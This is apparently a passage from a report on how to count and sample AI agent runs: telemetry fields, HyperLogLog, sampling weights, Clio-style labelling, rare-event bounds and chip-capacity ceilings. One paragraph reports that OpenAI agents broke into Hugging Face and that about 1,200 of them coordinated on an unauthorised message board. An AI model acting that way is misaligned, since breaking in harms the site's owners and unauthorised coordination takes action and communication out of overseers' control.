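GitHub also uses one field name, `user_initiated_interaction_count`, for two different counts. Under each outside agent, it is the number of jobs that users started, but at the top level of the report it is the number of prompts from other products. GitHub warns customers not to add the two counts together. A separate field gives the number of sessions, but only for whole organisations and enterprises. GitHub leaves out agents it can't identify, so the total is a minimum.

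Renaming a product can also cause double counting. In spring 2026, GitHub renamed its Copilot coding agent to Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent fields added to usage metrics* (2026), until 1 August reports would have a field under each name showing whether a person had used the agent, with the same value in both. A program that added the two fields would count every user twice.

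"Session" has yet another meaning at Ona, which provides development environments and counts every start of one as a session.

### Counting distinct runs across many servers

Adding counts of distinct users or runs can count some of them more than once. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now aggregate Copilot cloud agent active user counts* (2026) describes separate daily and weekly counts of users, because someone who uses the agent every day for a week is one weekly user but would be counted seven times if the daily counts were added. Similarly, if two servers each handle 1,000 runs and 400 of those runs use both, there are 1,600 distinct runs.

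The exact method is to collect every run identifier in one list and remove repeats. This is often practical. Even 4.32 million starts a day, the highest estimate for Anthropic's platform, would need only about 70 megabytes if each identifier took 16 bytes. But a company may have far more runs, or want separate totals for every customer, team and hour. An approximate method called HyperLogLog then saves a great deal of memory:

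1. A mathematical function turns each run identifier into a string of ones and zeros. The string looks random, but the same identifier always gives the same string.
2. The first few digits assign the identifier to one of *m* small counters, called registers.
3. The program counts how many zeros come before the first one in the remaining digits. The register keeps the highest number so far.
4. A formula combines all the registers into an estimate of how many different identifiers there were.

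The method works because long runs of zeros are rare. Only about one string in 1,024 begins with ten zeros, so a register that has recorded ten has probably received roughly a thousand different identifiers. One unusual string could easily make a single register's estimate too high, but combining many registers reduces the error. Repeated entries don't change the estimate, because the same identifier always produces the same number of zeros in the same register.

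Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, in *HyperLogLog*, give the typical size of the error:

*standard error ≈ 1.04 ÷ √m*

With 1,024 registers the standard error is about 3.3%, and with 16,384 it is about 0.8%. Halving the error takes four times as many registers. For 4.32 million runs, a standard error of 0.8% means that roughly two thirds of estimates would be within about 35,000 runs of the true number.

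To combine two servers' results, a program takes the higher value for each register. The result is the same as if one server had processed every identifier, provided both used the same function and number of registers. The program can't remove an identifier later because it keeps only the highest values, so the company has to exclude failed attempts before adding their identifiers, or count them separately.

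Two companies can combine their counts in this way only if they use the same identifier for the same run. Suppose a product maker and a model developer each count a million runs. The true total is one million if every run appears in both logs, and two million if none does. When each company creates its own identifiers, the combined estimate will be about two million in both cases, because a run that appears in both logs has a different identifier in each. The product maker could fix this by sending its run identifier with each request to the model.

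### Lost entries, deleted logs and privacy

Every method so far assumes that the entries reached the log. One of Coder's counters records how many entries from a logging component never reached the main server and the reason for each loss, such as a full buffer or a failed attempt to send. A company that publishes a count of runs could publish this kind of loss rate beside it.

The effect of lost log entries depends on the counting rule. If 2% of entries are lost at random, a count of start entries will be 2% too low, and a count that requires both a start and an end entry will miss about 4% of runs. But if a run is counted when any of its entries remains, a run with two entries has only a one in 2,500 chance of being missed. Real losses are unlikely to be random, because buffers tend to fill up when many agents start at once. Counts may therefore be least accurate at the highest peaks.

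Investigators can sometimes count agents afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used transcripts and reconstructed message data to identify roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands launched, that had communicated on an unauthorised message board.

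That kind of work is impossible once the logs are gone. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, tested Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents. Agentverse kept logs only for a limited recent period, with no way to search them. Customers had to request the latest entries repeatedly, so anyone who checked too seldom would permanently miss runs. A company can keep daily totals after it deletes the entries, but it can't recalculate them if it finds a mistake or changes its definition of a run.

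Keeping logs for longer puts privacy at risk, because an agent's records may include medical details, passwords or private messages. Counting agents requires only the time and type of each event, and identifiers for the run, its parent and the session. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the OpenTelemetry format includes the full text of prompts and tool calls only if someone opts in. A company could therefore delete the text after a few days, or never record it, and keep the fields it needs for counting.

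Those fields can still reveal personal information. A year of session times could show when an employee works or how often a patient contacts a clinic. Replacing names with random identifiers helps, but not if a person keeps the same identifier across sessions. Using a new identifier for each run avoids that, but the company can then no longer count distinct users. Coder's report to its own billing server contains only an hourly total and an identifier for the customer's installation. This protects individuals well, but anyone who receives only those totals has to trust that the customer's software joined and closed its runs correctly.

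## How is agent use estimated from a sample?

Complete logs can show how many runs there were, but someone has to read them to learn what the agents were doing. A billion actions are too many for people to read, and customers would object to people trying. A developer can instead draw a random sample, have a model label it and scale up the result. The result depends heavily on the unit sampled, because a random sample of actions is not a random sample of agents.

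### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. It could not reliably link requests, so it treated each call as a separate observation. Claude read each call in context, including the customer's standing instructions and the preceding conversation. It then labelled the field of work, the complexity of the goal and whether a person seemed to be involved, and scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 each.

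| Claude's label | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a need for approval | 80% |
| A person involved in some way | 73% |
| An irreversible action | 0.8% |

No other field made up more than a few percent of calls. People were less involved in harder work. Claude detected a person in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

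Anthropic could study whole sessions in Claude Code, which showed how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic couldn't have found either pattern from unconnected tool calls, because both depend on what the same person did earlier.

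With nearly a million random draws, the margin of sampling error on the 73% figure is only about 0.1 percentage points. The study's other limits are much more serious. It covers one developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and its only whole sessions come from a product that people use mostly for programming. Claude often couldn't tell real actions from tests. It also couldn't see checks that happen later in a customer's own system, so a call that looks unsupervised may go to a human reviewer. The most important limit for counting agents is that deployments that make many calls are over-represented, as Anthropic acknowledges they are.

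### How sampling calls distorts a count of runs

Suppose a company has 100 coding runs of 200 tool calls each and 900 customer support runs of two calls each in one day. Coding is 10% of the runs but 92% of the calls. An analyst who samples 1% of the calls will get about 200 from coding and 18 from support.

Multiplying the number of sampled calls by 100 gives the right number of calls, but doing the same with runs greatly overestimates the number of runs. A coding run makes 200 calls, so the chance that at least one of them is sampled is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. For a support run, the chance is only 2%. The sample therefore includes calls from about 87 coding runs and 18 support runs. Multiplying their total by 100 gives more than 10,000 runs, when there were 1,000.

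| | Coding | Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual runs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Actual calls | 20,000 | 1,800 | 21,800 |
| Calls in a 1% sample | 200 | 18 | 218 |
| Runs with at least one call in the sample | 87 | 18 | 105 |
| Those runs, multiplied by 100 | 8,660 | 1,790 | 10,450 |

The cause is much the same as with snapshots, where long runs are more likely to be seen. It also affects percentages. If people supervised every coding run and no support runs, they would be involved in 92% of calls but only 10% of runs. Anthropic's 73% therefore can't be read as the share of agents that have a person involved.

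The same caution applies to software engineering's share. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' work on GitHub, averages 45.6 tool calls per session among sessions with a non-empty log. If software runs on Anthropic's API were that long and all other runs averaged five calls, software would account for half of the calls but about 10% of the runs. If the other runs averaged 20 calls, software would account for about 30% of the runs. The sample is still right for measuring the volume of agent activity, which is how Anthropic describes it.

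### Two ways to estimate runs correctly

An analyst can correct the count by weighting each sampled call by the inverse of the number of calls in its run. Each of the 200 coding calls counts as 1/200 of a run, and each of the 18 support calls counts as half a run. These add up to one coding run and nine support runs, and multiplying by 100 gives the true numbers, 100 and 900. The analyst keeps all the sampled calls, even when several come from the same run, because the weights already account for a longer run's greater chance of being sampled.

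Alternatively, the software can sample whole runs with a hash function, which turns each run identifier into a random-looking value, as in HyperLogLog. The software keeps a run if its value falls in the lowest 1% of the range, and every server that handles part of the run makes the same choice. Each run has a 1% chance of selection however many calls it makes, so the analyst can estimate the total number of runs by multiplying the number kept by 100.

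Both methods are right on average, but in the example weighting has the smaller chance error. About two thirds of weighted estimates would be within 210 runs of the true total of 1,000, while the same share of hash-sampling estimates would be within 315. The gap is much wider for coding runs alone, where the typical error is about seven runs with weighting and 100 with hashing. The hashing error is so large because a 1% sample of runs contains only one coding run on average, and more than a third of the time it contains none.

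The error from hashing matters less for large fleets. With 4.32 million runs a day, hashing at 1% would give a typical error of about 0.5%. Hashing also preserves every step of the runs it selects, so an analyst can see what an agent did before and after a risky action. To keep subagents with their parents, the software can hash the session identifier instead of the run identifier. If operators choose their own identifiers, an auditor should add a secret value to the hash so that they can't pick identifiers that always fall outside the sample.

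Both methods need linked sessions. The analyst can't weight a call without knowing how many calls its run made, including later ones. The software needs an identifier that appears in every request of a run to hash that run.

Analysts may be able to roughly correct for this by using the conversation history in each API request. Every run that uses tools has one first tool call, so an analyst could count only the sampled calls with no earlier tool call in their history. In the example, the sample would contain about ten of these, which again gives 1,000 runs. However, if software deletes old messages, a later call could look like a first one. Some models also request several tools at once, and all of those calls would look like first calls unless the analyst grouped them. Reopened conversations would cause an undercount, because the old history would hide the start of a new run.

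### Keeping a trace at its start or after its end

Companies that log their own agents often have linked traces and can sample them whole. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two times at which software can decide whether to keep a trace. In head sampling, the software decides as early as possible, without inspecting the whole trace. In tail sampling, it decides once all or most of the spans are available.

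Head sampling usually works like the hash method. Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* gives an example in which each trace has a random number below 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion, and the software keeps the trace if this number reaches a threshold. With the threshold 99% of the way up the range, the software keeps 1% of traces, so each one needs a weight of 100:

*weight = 1 ÷ chance of keeping the trace*

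The weight changes whenever the sampling rate does. If a company keeps 10% of traces in the morning and 1% in the afternoon, each morning trace gets a weight of 10 and each afternoon trace a weight of 100. OpenTelemetry's newer specification lets programs pass on the sampling rate they applied, so an analyst doesn't have to reconstruct it later.

Tail sampling lets a company keep the traces it most wants to examine. Suppose 200 of a day's 10,000 traces contain an error. The company keeps all 200, along with a random 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. Errors then appear in 29% of the kept traces, compared with 2% of the original ones. To recover the true figures, the analyst gives each error trace a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 20. Giving every trace the same average weight, about 14.5, would produce an estimate of about 2,900 error traces instead of 200.

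A company can also use both methods. If it keeps 10% of all traces at the start and then applies the same tail rules, a trace's overall chance of being kept is its chance at the first stage multiplied by its chance at the second. Error traces then need a weight of 10, and the others need a weight of 200. But weighting cannot account for a group that had no chance of selection. If the rules discard every successful run shorter than a minute, the sample cannot be used to estimate how many there were.

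Long-running agents make tail sampling harder because the software has to store their spans until it decides whether to keep them. If it decides after ten minutes, an error in the third hour can't affect the decision. OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of machines, and that an overloaded system may need to fall back on a simpler sampling method. The software should record when it switches methods, because the switch changes the sampling weights.

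A company that wants only the number of runs doesn't need to estimate it from a sample. It can add one to a counter for each run before it discards any traces. OpenTelemetry suggests avoiding sampling when people use the data only as totals that software can calculate in advance.

### Clio and the uses it leaves out

A random sample still contains private text. Anthropic's answer is a system called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, which has Claude read conversations so that people don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

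1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software handles simple questions, such as the number of turns.
2. Software converts the answers to one of these questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are similar.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
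4. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes groups that still reveal private information.
6. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad category to a narrow one.

To test the method, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Agents' logs would presumably cost more because they are longer.

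The February study used the same approach for tool calls and left out groups with too few calls or too few customers. This can hide an unusual use even when it accounts for many calls. Suppose one bank's agent makes 10,000 of the sampled calls and moves money in a way that no other customer's agent does. If those calls form their own group, the system drops it because it has only one customer. New and specialised uses are the most likely to be left out this way, although they may be the ones that safety researchers most want to find. Readers can therefore learn little about what a single customer might be doing from the published groups, even if those groups look low-risk.

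Stronger privacy protection widens the gap. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an audit in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published groups. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies, which will remove more small groups.

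Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish, so an unusual use may still be included in a vaguer category. Anthropic could show how much is missing by reporting the share of sampled calls in discarded groups. That share would usually reveal little about any customer, and readers would know whether the published groups covered 99% of calls or 70%.

### When the labels are wrong

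Sampling more calls doesn't fix mistakes in the labels. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that when Claude labeled a call as having no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. One cause is that a conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent. For example, an agent that screens comments for abuse reads messages from people who may not know it exists.

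The 73% figure is therefore an upper limit. If nobody was involved in 10% of the calls labeled "person involved", the true share would be about 66%. The share of calls with nobody involved would rise from 27% to 34%, a change about 70 times the margin of chance error.

Small error rates matter even more for rare labels. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. If Claude mislabeled one in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, about 5,000 of those 8,000 labels would be wrong and the true rate would be only 0.3%. If Claude also missed some irreversible actions, the true rate would be higher than 0.3%.

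Researchers would normally have people check a few hundred labels of each kind, estimate the error rates and adjust the totals. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic from inspecting customers' calls, so it validated the labels on internal data where it could. The error rates on internal data may not match those on customers' data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a similar problem in a later pilot, where outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data.

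The wording of a question can also produce false reports of a problem. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. An option such as "nothing notable" makes this less likely. The prompts for group titles also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance might appear under "uncredentialed legal advice". In the original tests of Clio, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group. Those tests covered only topics, so the 3% is not an error rate for judgements about behaviour.

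The groups are a poor measure of how common something is. Running the process twice on the same data produces different groups, and one topic may split into several groups because Claude worded its summaries differently. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

Records that don't depend on a model's judgement provide a better check. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with automatic records of whether lines of code had changed. The records showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. A similar comparison could test the label for human involvement, since users approve actions through Claude Code. It wouldn't cover approvals given in a customer's own software.

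### Events too rare to appear in the sample

A sample may contain no examples of an event that does happen. Suppose an event makes up a share *p* of all calls and an analyst makes *n* independent draws. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing none, the analyst sets this chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If an event never appears in a random sample, then with 95% confidence its true rate is no higher than about three divided by the number of draws. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 998,481 calls, the limit is about three in a million. A service that handled a billion calls a month could have about 3,000 such events a month and stay within that limit.

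The limit is looser for runs than for calls. If each run makes 200 calls and each affected run contains one harmful call, three harmful calls per million calls correspond to six affected runs per 10,000 runs.

Clustered calls weaken the limit further. An agent renaming files may make 200 harmless calls in a row, and the last 199 add little evidence about other agents. Suppose an analyst collects a million calls by keeping 5,000 whole runs of 200 calls each, and finds no agent trying to steal passwords. If such an agent would try throughout its run, the sample has only 5,000 independent observations. The limit is then three in 5,000, or 600 in a million, which is 200 times the limit of three in a million that would apply if every call were independent.

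Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent draws with this formula:

*effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *m* is the number of calls sampled from each run, and *r* measures how similar calls in the same run are, from 0 (no more alike than any other calls) to 1 (identical). With 200 calls per run and an *r* of 0.1, a million calls give about as much information as 48,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 63 in a million. Calls from different runs by the same customer may also be similar, so an analyst may need to treat the customer as the cluster. In its June study, Anthropic made a comparable adjustment to its error calculations for the similarity of sessions from the same user.

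Drawing individual calls at random from all traffic, as Anthropic did in February, largely avoids this problem for the period sampled. The problem returns when someone uses the result to predict the next month, because a new customer could start thousands of runs that do something no earlier customer's agents did. Having more calls in the old sample would not make the prediction account for those runs.

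Labelling errors and minimum group sizes also raise the limit. If Claude detects only half of the harmful calls, a sample with no detected cases has a limit of six in a million instead of three. A reader who sees only published groups can't tell whether an event was absent or too rare to publish. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum group size. With a minimum of 50 calls, the system could have found 49 cases and discarded them. The 95% limit would then be about 62 in a million. If all the calls came from one customer, the published results would set no useful limit.

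### How later studies draw their samples

The same problem of choosing a unit arises in Anthropic's later studies. The *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) notes that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. A single job might therefore count as a search, a repair and a test. Coding's share of API traffic had grown, but because it was spread over many categories, the ten most common tasks took up about the same share as before, and someone who looked only at those ten could miss the growth.

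The timing of a sample also matters. Earlier Economic Index reports each used seven days of data, but in June 2026 Anthropic switched to sampling a small share of conversations every day. Tax-related conversations in the United States show why this helps. On 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, they were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample that included the deadline would have greatly overstated how common tax work is over a year.

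For a survey linked to usage data, Anthropic took up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five. The cap prevents a few heavy users from dominating the results, so it suits questions about people. Estimating the total number of sessions from the same data would require weights. If one person had 200 sessions and another had 20, each sampled session would need a weight of 10 for the first person and 1 for the second. The excluded people would need a separate estimate.

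Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the method. In the 2026 pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR designed its study to compare Claude Code conversations from the weeks before and after a new model's release. Anthropic included only individual users' accounts and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the outside researchers had no data on the agents that businesses build and run through the API.

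## How many agents could the available chips run?

The agents that businesses run through an API are missing from most published samples, but each of them needs a chip to run its model. Researchers can estimate from public sales data how many AI chips exist, and then calculate how many agents those chips could run at once:

*agents at once = chips × tokens per second per chip × share of time in use × share given to agents ÷ tokens per second per agent*

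The tokens here are those that models write. Reading also takes computing power, so a chip writes fewer tokens per second when agents read a lot.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI chips installed and working | 3.4 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | The most one chip can write for all the agents that share it | 1,765 |
| Share of time in use | Actual work as a share of that maximum | 50% |
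| Share given to agents | The part of the work that isn't training, chatbots or anything else | 12.8% |
| Tokens per second per agent | The average speed at which one agent writes | 35 |

Most of these values come from *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips, which together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated that if all these chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download, they could generate about 6 billion tokens a second, or 1,765 per chip. This assumes 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. The figure of 35 tokens per second is Epoch AI's rough minimum for a service that feels acceptable.

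The 12.8% share given to agents is the product of two figures. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) conservatively assumes that 20% of computing power serves paying customers. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for serving models, cites an OpenAI figure that Codex wrote 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT for enterprise customers, though OpenAI's business customers may not resemble those of other companies. The 50% for time in use is purely an assumption.

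With these values, about 11 million agents would be running at once. If every chip ran agents at full capacity around the clock, the number would be 171 million. The two shares account for this nearly 16-fold difference, and they are the inputs outsiders know least about.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a forecast by Jason Li, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* Li counts one continuously running session of a model as one agent, so the forecast is of a stock, not of starts. It has four steps:

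1. Li took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 2025 through 2027. AI chips need this fast memory, and a shortage of it limits how many chips manufacturers can make.
2. Li converted the memory into a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300. Each GB300 has about 288 gigabytes, so a million terabytes is enough for about 3.5 million chips.
3. Li multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once, which depends on the model.
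4. To compare agents with people, Li converted running time into working weeks. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people working 40 hours each.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the resulting ranges. In the table, the worker figures for Claude Fable 5 are its agent figures multiplied by 4.2.

| Model | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
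|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 to 60 million | 126 to 252 million |
| All the frontier models considered | 30 to 170 million | 140 to 720 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The DeepSeek estimate relies on benchmarks of how many agents a chip can serve. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes one such test, which replays real coding sessions, including tool calls, and keeps every simulated agent active throughout. The tester sets a minimum level of service and finds how many agents the hardware can support at that level. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis set speed targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent.

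Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia results of 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, an older chip. If Li used the 57.5 figure, 1.9 billion agents would require about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each of those chips would then run only one to five frontier agents.

The comparison with workers is based on hours and doesn't account for output. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, arrives at only 6.8 million "digital employees", but assumes they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. However, it projects that agents operating ordinary desktop software would be no faster than people, because they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

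### What changes the answer

Batch size, the number of agents that a group of chips serves together, has a large effect. To write one more token, the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. For Kimi K2.6 that means reading about 500 gigabytes, but a single reading serves the whole batch. Epoch AI worked out how long a rack of 72 GB200 chips would take to read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000 for each of *B* agents:

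*time in milliseconds ≈ 869 + 0.5B, for up to about 869 agents*

*time in milliseconds ≈ 1.5B, for more than that*

Almost all of the fixed 869 milliseconds is spent reading the weights a thousand times. Reading each agent's stored context adds half a millisecond. In larger batches, the calculations take longer than the reading, so adding agents only slows all of them down.

| Agents in the batch | Time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each agent |
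|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

Real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design. The model fit best when it assumed that chips reached 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of five milliseconds per token. In a more detailed version of the calculation, these losses cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The tests with the highest output used far fewer chips than a full rack, so even the lower figure is an extrapolation.

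Context length matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Agents tend to have long inputs, but the second estimate is probably too low for them because Epoch AI assumed that the model processes all of the input from scratch for each request. Most of the input to an agent's next call repeats earlier text, and the server may already have stored the calculations for that text.

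Agents also spend time waiting for tools. An agent that waits for a third of its running time, as in the earlier example of a one-hour job, averages about 23 tokens a second instead of 35, so the same chips can support 50% more agents. Counting agents that wait for people would raise the number further, since a session that is idle 80% of the time needs only a fifth as much capacity as one that generates tokens continuously.

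A waiting agent may still take up memory. With 128,000 tokens of context, the stored calculations for Kimi K2.6 use about 4.5 gigabytes per agent. A GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 such agents but can keep only about 300 writing at once at 35 tokens a second each. Memory therefore becomes the tighter limit once agents wait more than about 90% of the time. Operators can make room for more agents by moving stored context to slower memory or disk, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes as necessary for long conversations.

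The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the case in which every chip runs agents at full capacity.

| Assumption | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| Starting case, with 25,000 tokens of input | 171 million |
| 8,000 tokens of input | 571 million |
| 128,000 tokens of input | 14 million |
| No more than 100 agents per rack, to give each a faster service | 4.8 million |
| Agents wait for tools a third of the time | 257 million |
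| Training and other work take 80% of capacity | 34 million |

Model size could change the result as much as context length does. In Li's forecast, the same chips run 30 to 60 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can't calculate the cost of running the leading closed models directly, because their developers keep the designs secret. GPT-5.5's price per token written was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6, which suggests it costs more to run, but part of the gap may be profit.

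The amount set aside for training is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), a list of its publications, includes a finding that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. Much of the world's capacity also lies outside the leading AI developers, and Epoch AI lists robotics, biology and recommender systems among the other uses of that capacity. Chips reserved for research may still run agents, however, since developers may use their own agents for some of that research.

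### From a ceiling to a count

Li's figures are upper limits, showing how many agents the chips could run if they did nothing else. In practice, some chips will be waiting for a data centre to open, idle at night, or busy with other work. To estimate how many agents are actually running, researchers would need to know how heavily operators use their chips, what share of that use goes to agents, which models the agents run on, and how fast an average agent generates text. This would give the average number of agents running at once. To estimate how many are started over a given period, researchers would also need to know how long an average run lasts.

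OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, has some data on how use is divided between agents and humans. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. Inc. Russia explains that these are seven-day averages and that OpenRouter sorts each customer key into an agent, human or mixed group. OpenRouter uses seven signals to do this, including how often the key's requests call tools and how much time passes between requests.

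Excluding the mixed group, agents account for 84% of the tokens. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens are stored text that models reread, which takes much less computation than processing new text. If rereading took no computation and humans' requests involved no rereading, agents' share of the work would be about 44%. Their true share of chip time could be higher or lower, because rereading takes some computation and the mixed group may be large. Multiplying chip capacity by 84% would therefore probably overstate the number of agents.

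The number of agents can also be estimated from the tokens that models actually process. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a research and newsletter business, that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion a second, including both tokens read and tokens written. If models read 25 tokens for each one they write, they write about 190 million a second, enough for 5.5 million agents writing 35 tokens a second each. This assumes that every token came from agents. At the median Copilot call's much higher ratio of reading to writing, the number falls to about half a million agents. Both figures are far below the 171 million agents that the chips could support.

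### Will demand catch up?

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might want. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million written tokens per person per day if models read 25 tokens for each one they write. One agent writing 35 tokens a second would produce that many in eight hours. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at one of these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

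The Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, could meet all of that demand if inputs were short, but only the lower part of the range if inputs were 128,000 tokens long. The demand estimate is weak evidence about current use, because it applies the habits of two rich technology companies to about 14 million engineers. It is more useful for judging whether chips could become scarce.

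Epoch AI's proxies for demand were growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. A later study by Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, although raw computing power in 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on the study, Li compared the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 and put the growth in capacity between 4.2- and 5.1-fold with 90% probability.

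Li's measure assumes 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens per request, so it suits agents better than the May calculation does. It also gives more weight to chips with more and faster memory. By this measure, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity for agents, but only 50% of the peak computing power. The measure estimates potential output, however, and when Li checked it with a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Li expects growth to slow because the step from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large.

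If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity more than doubles each year. Chips would then sit idle less, and the ceiling would become a better guide to how much work models do. But scarcity would raise prices, and customers who switched to smaller models could run more agents on the same chips.

Demand could also fall short of the projected computing power. Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of that power to serve customers at current API prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading developers' annualised revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would pay for only 4% to 8% of the computing power at the same prices.

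The revenue estimate also helps check the agent numbers. If it is based on the range for Claude Fable 5, which also spans a factor of two, customers would pay about $50 per agent-hour. That is broadly similar to the minimum of $71 calculated from OpenAI's internal figures. But current prices won't last. Stewart cites an Epoch AI finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, so by late 2027 $1 trillion could pay for many more agents as capable as today's.

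### Estimating without the operators' help

The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't require cooperation from anyone who runs agents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips from companies' earnings reports, analysts' estimates and media coverage. A firm that registers none of its agents and deletes all its logs still uses chips that appear in someone's sales figures. The global total even includes smuggled chips, which a survey of chip owners would probably miss. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025.

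The total is based on Epoch AI's sales data for dedicated AI chips, so it leaves out agents that run on small models on laptops and home computers. Better software can also increase the number of agents a chip can run after it is sold, so an estimate made in 2026 may be too low for the same hardware a year later.

For a single site, the calculation can set an upper limit on how many agents an uncooperative operator could be running at once. Suppose investigators learn, perhaps from a legally required report, that a company has 10,000 GB300 chips. At one to five agents per chip, it could run at most about 50,000 agents on frontier models at once. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the rate in Nvidia's test, it could run 575,000. If the company reported two million agents working simultaneously, investigators would know that most of them were waiting, used a much smaller model or ran somewhere else.

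## What must be reported by law about compute and use?

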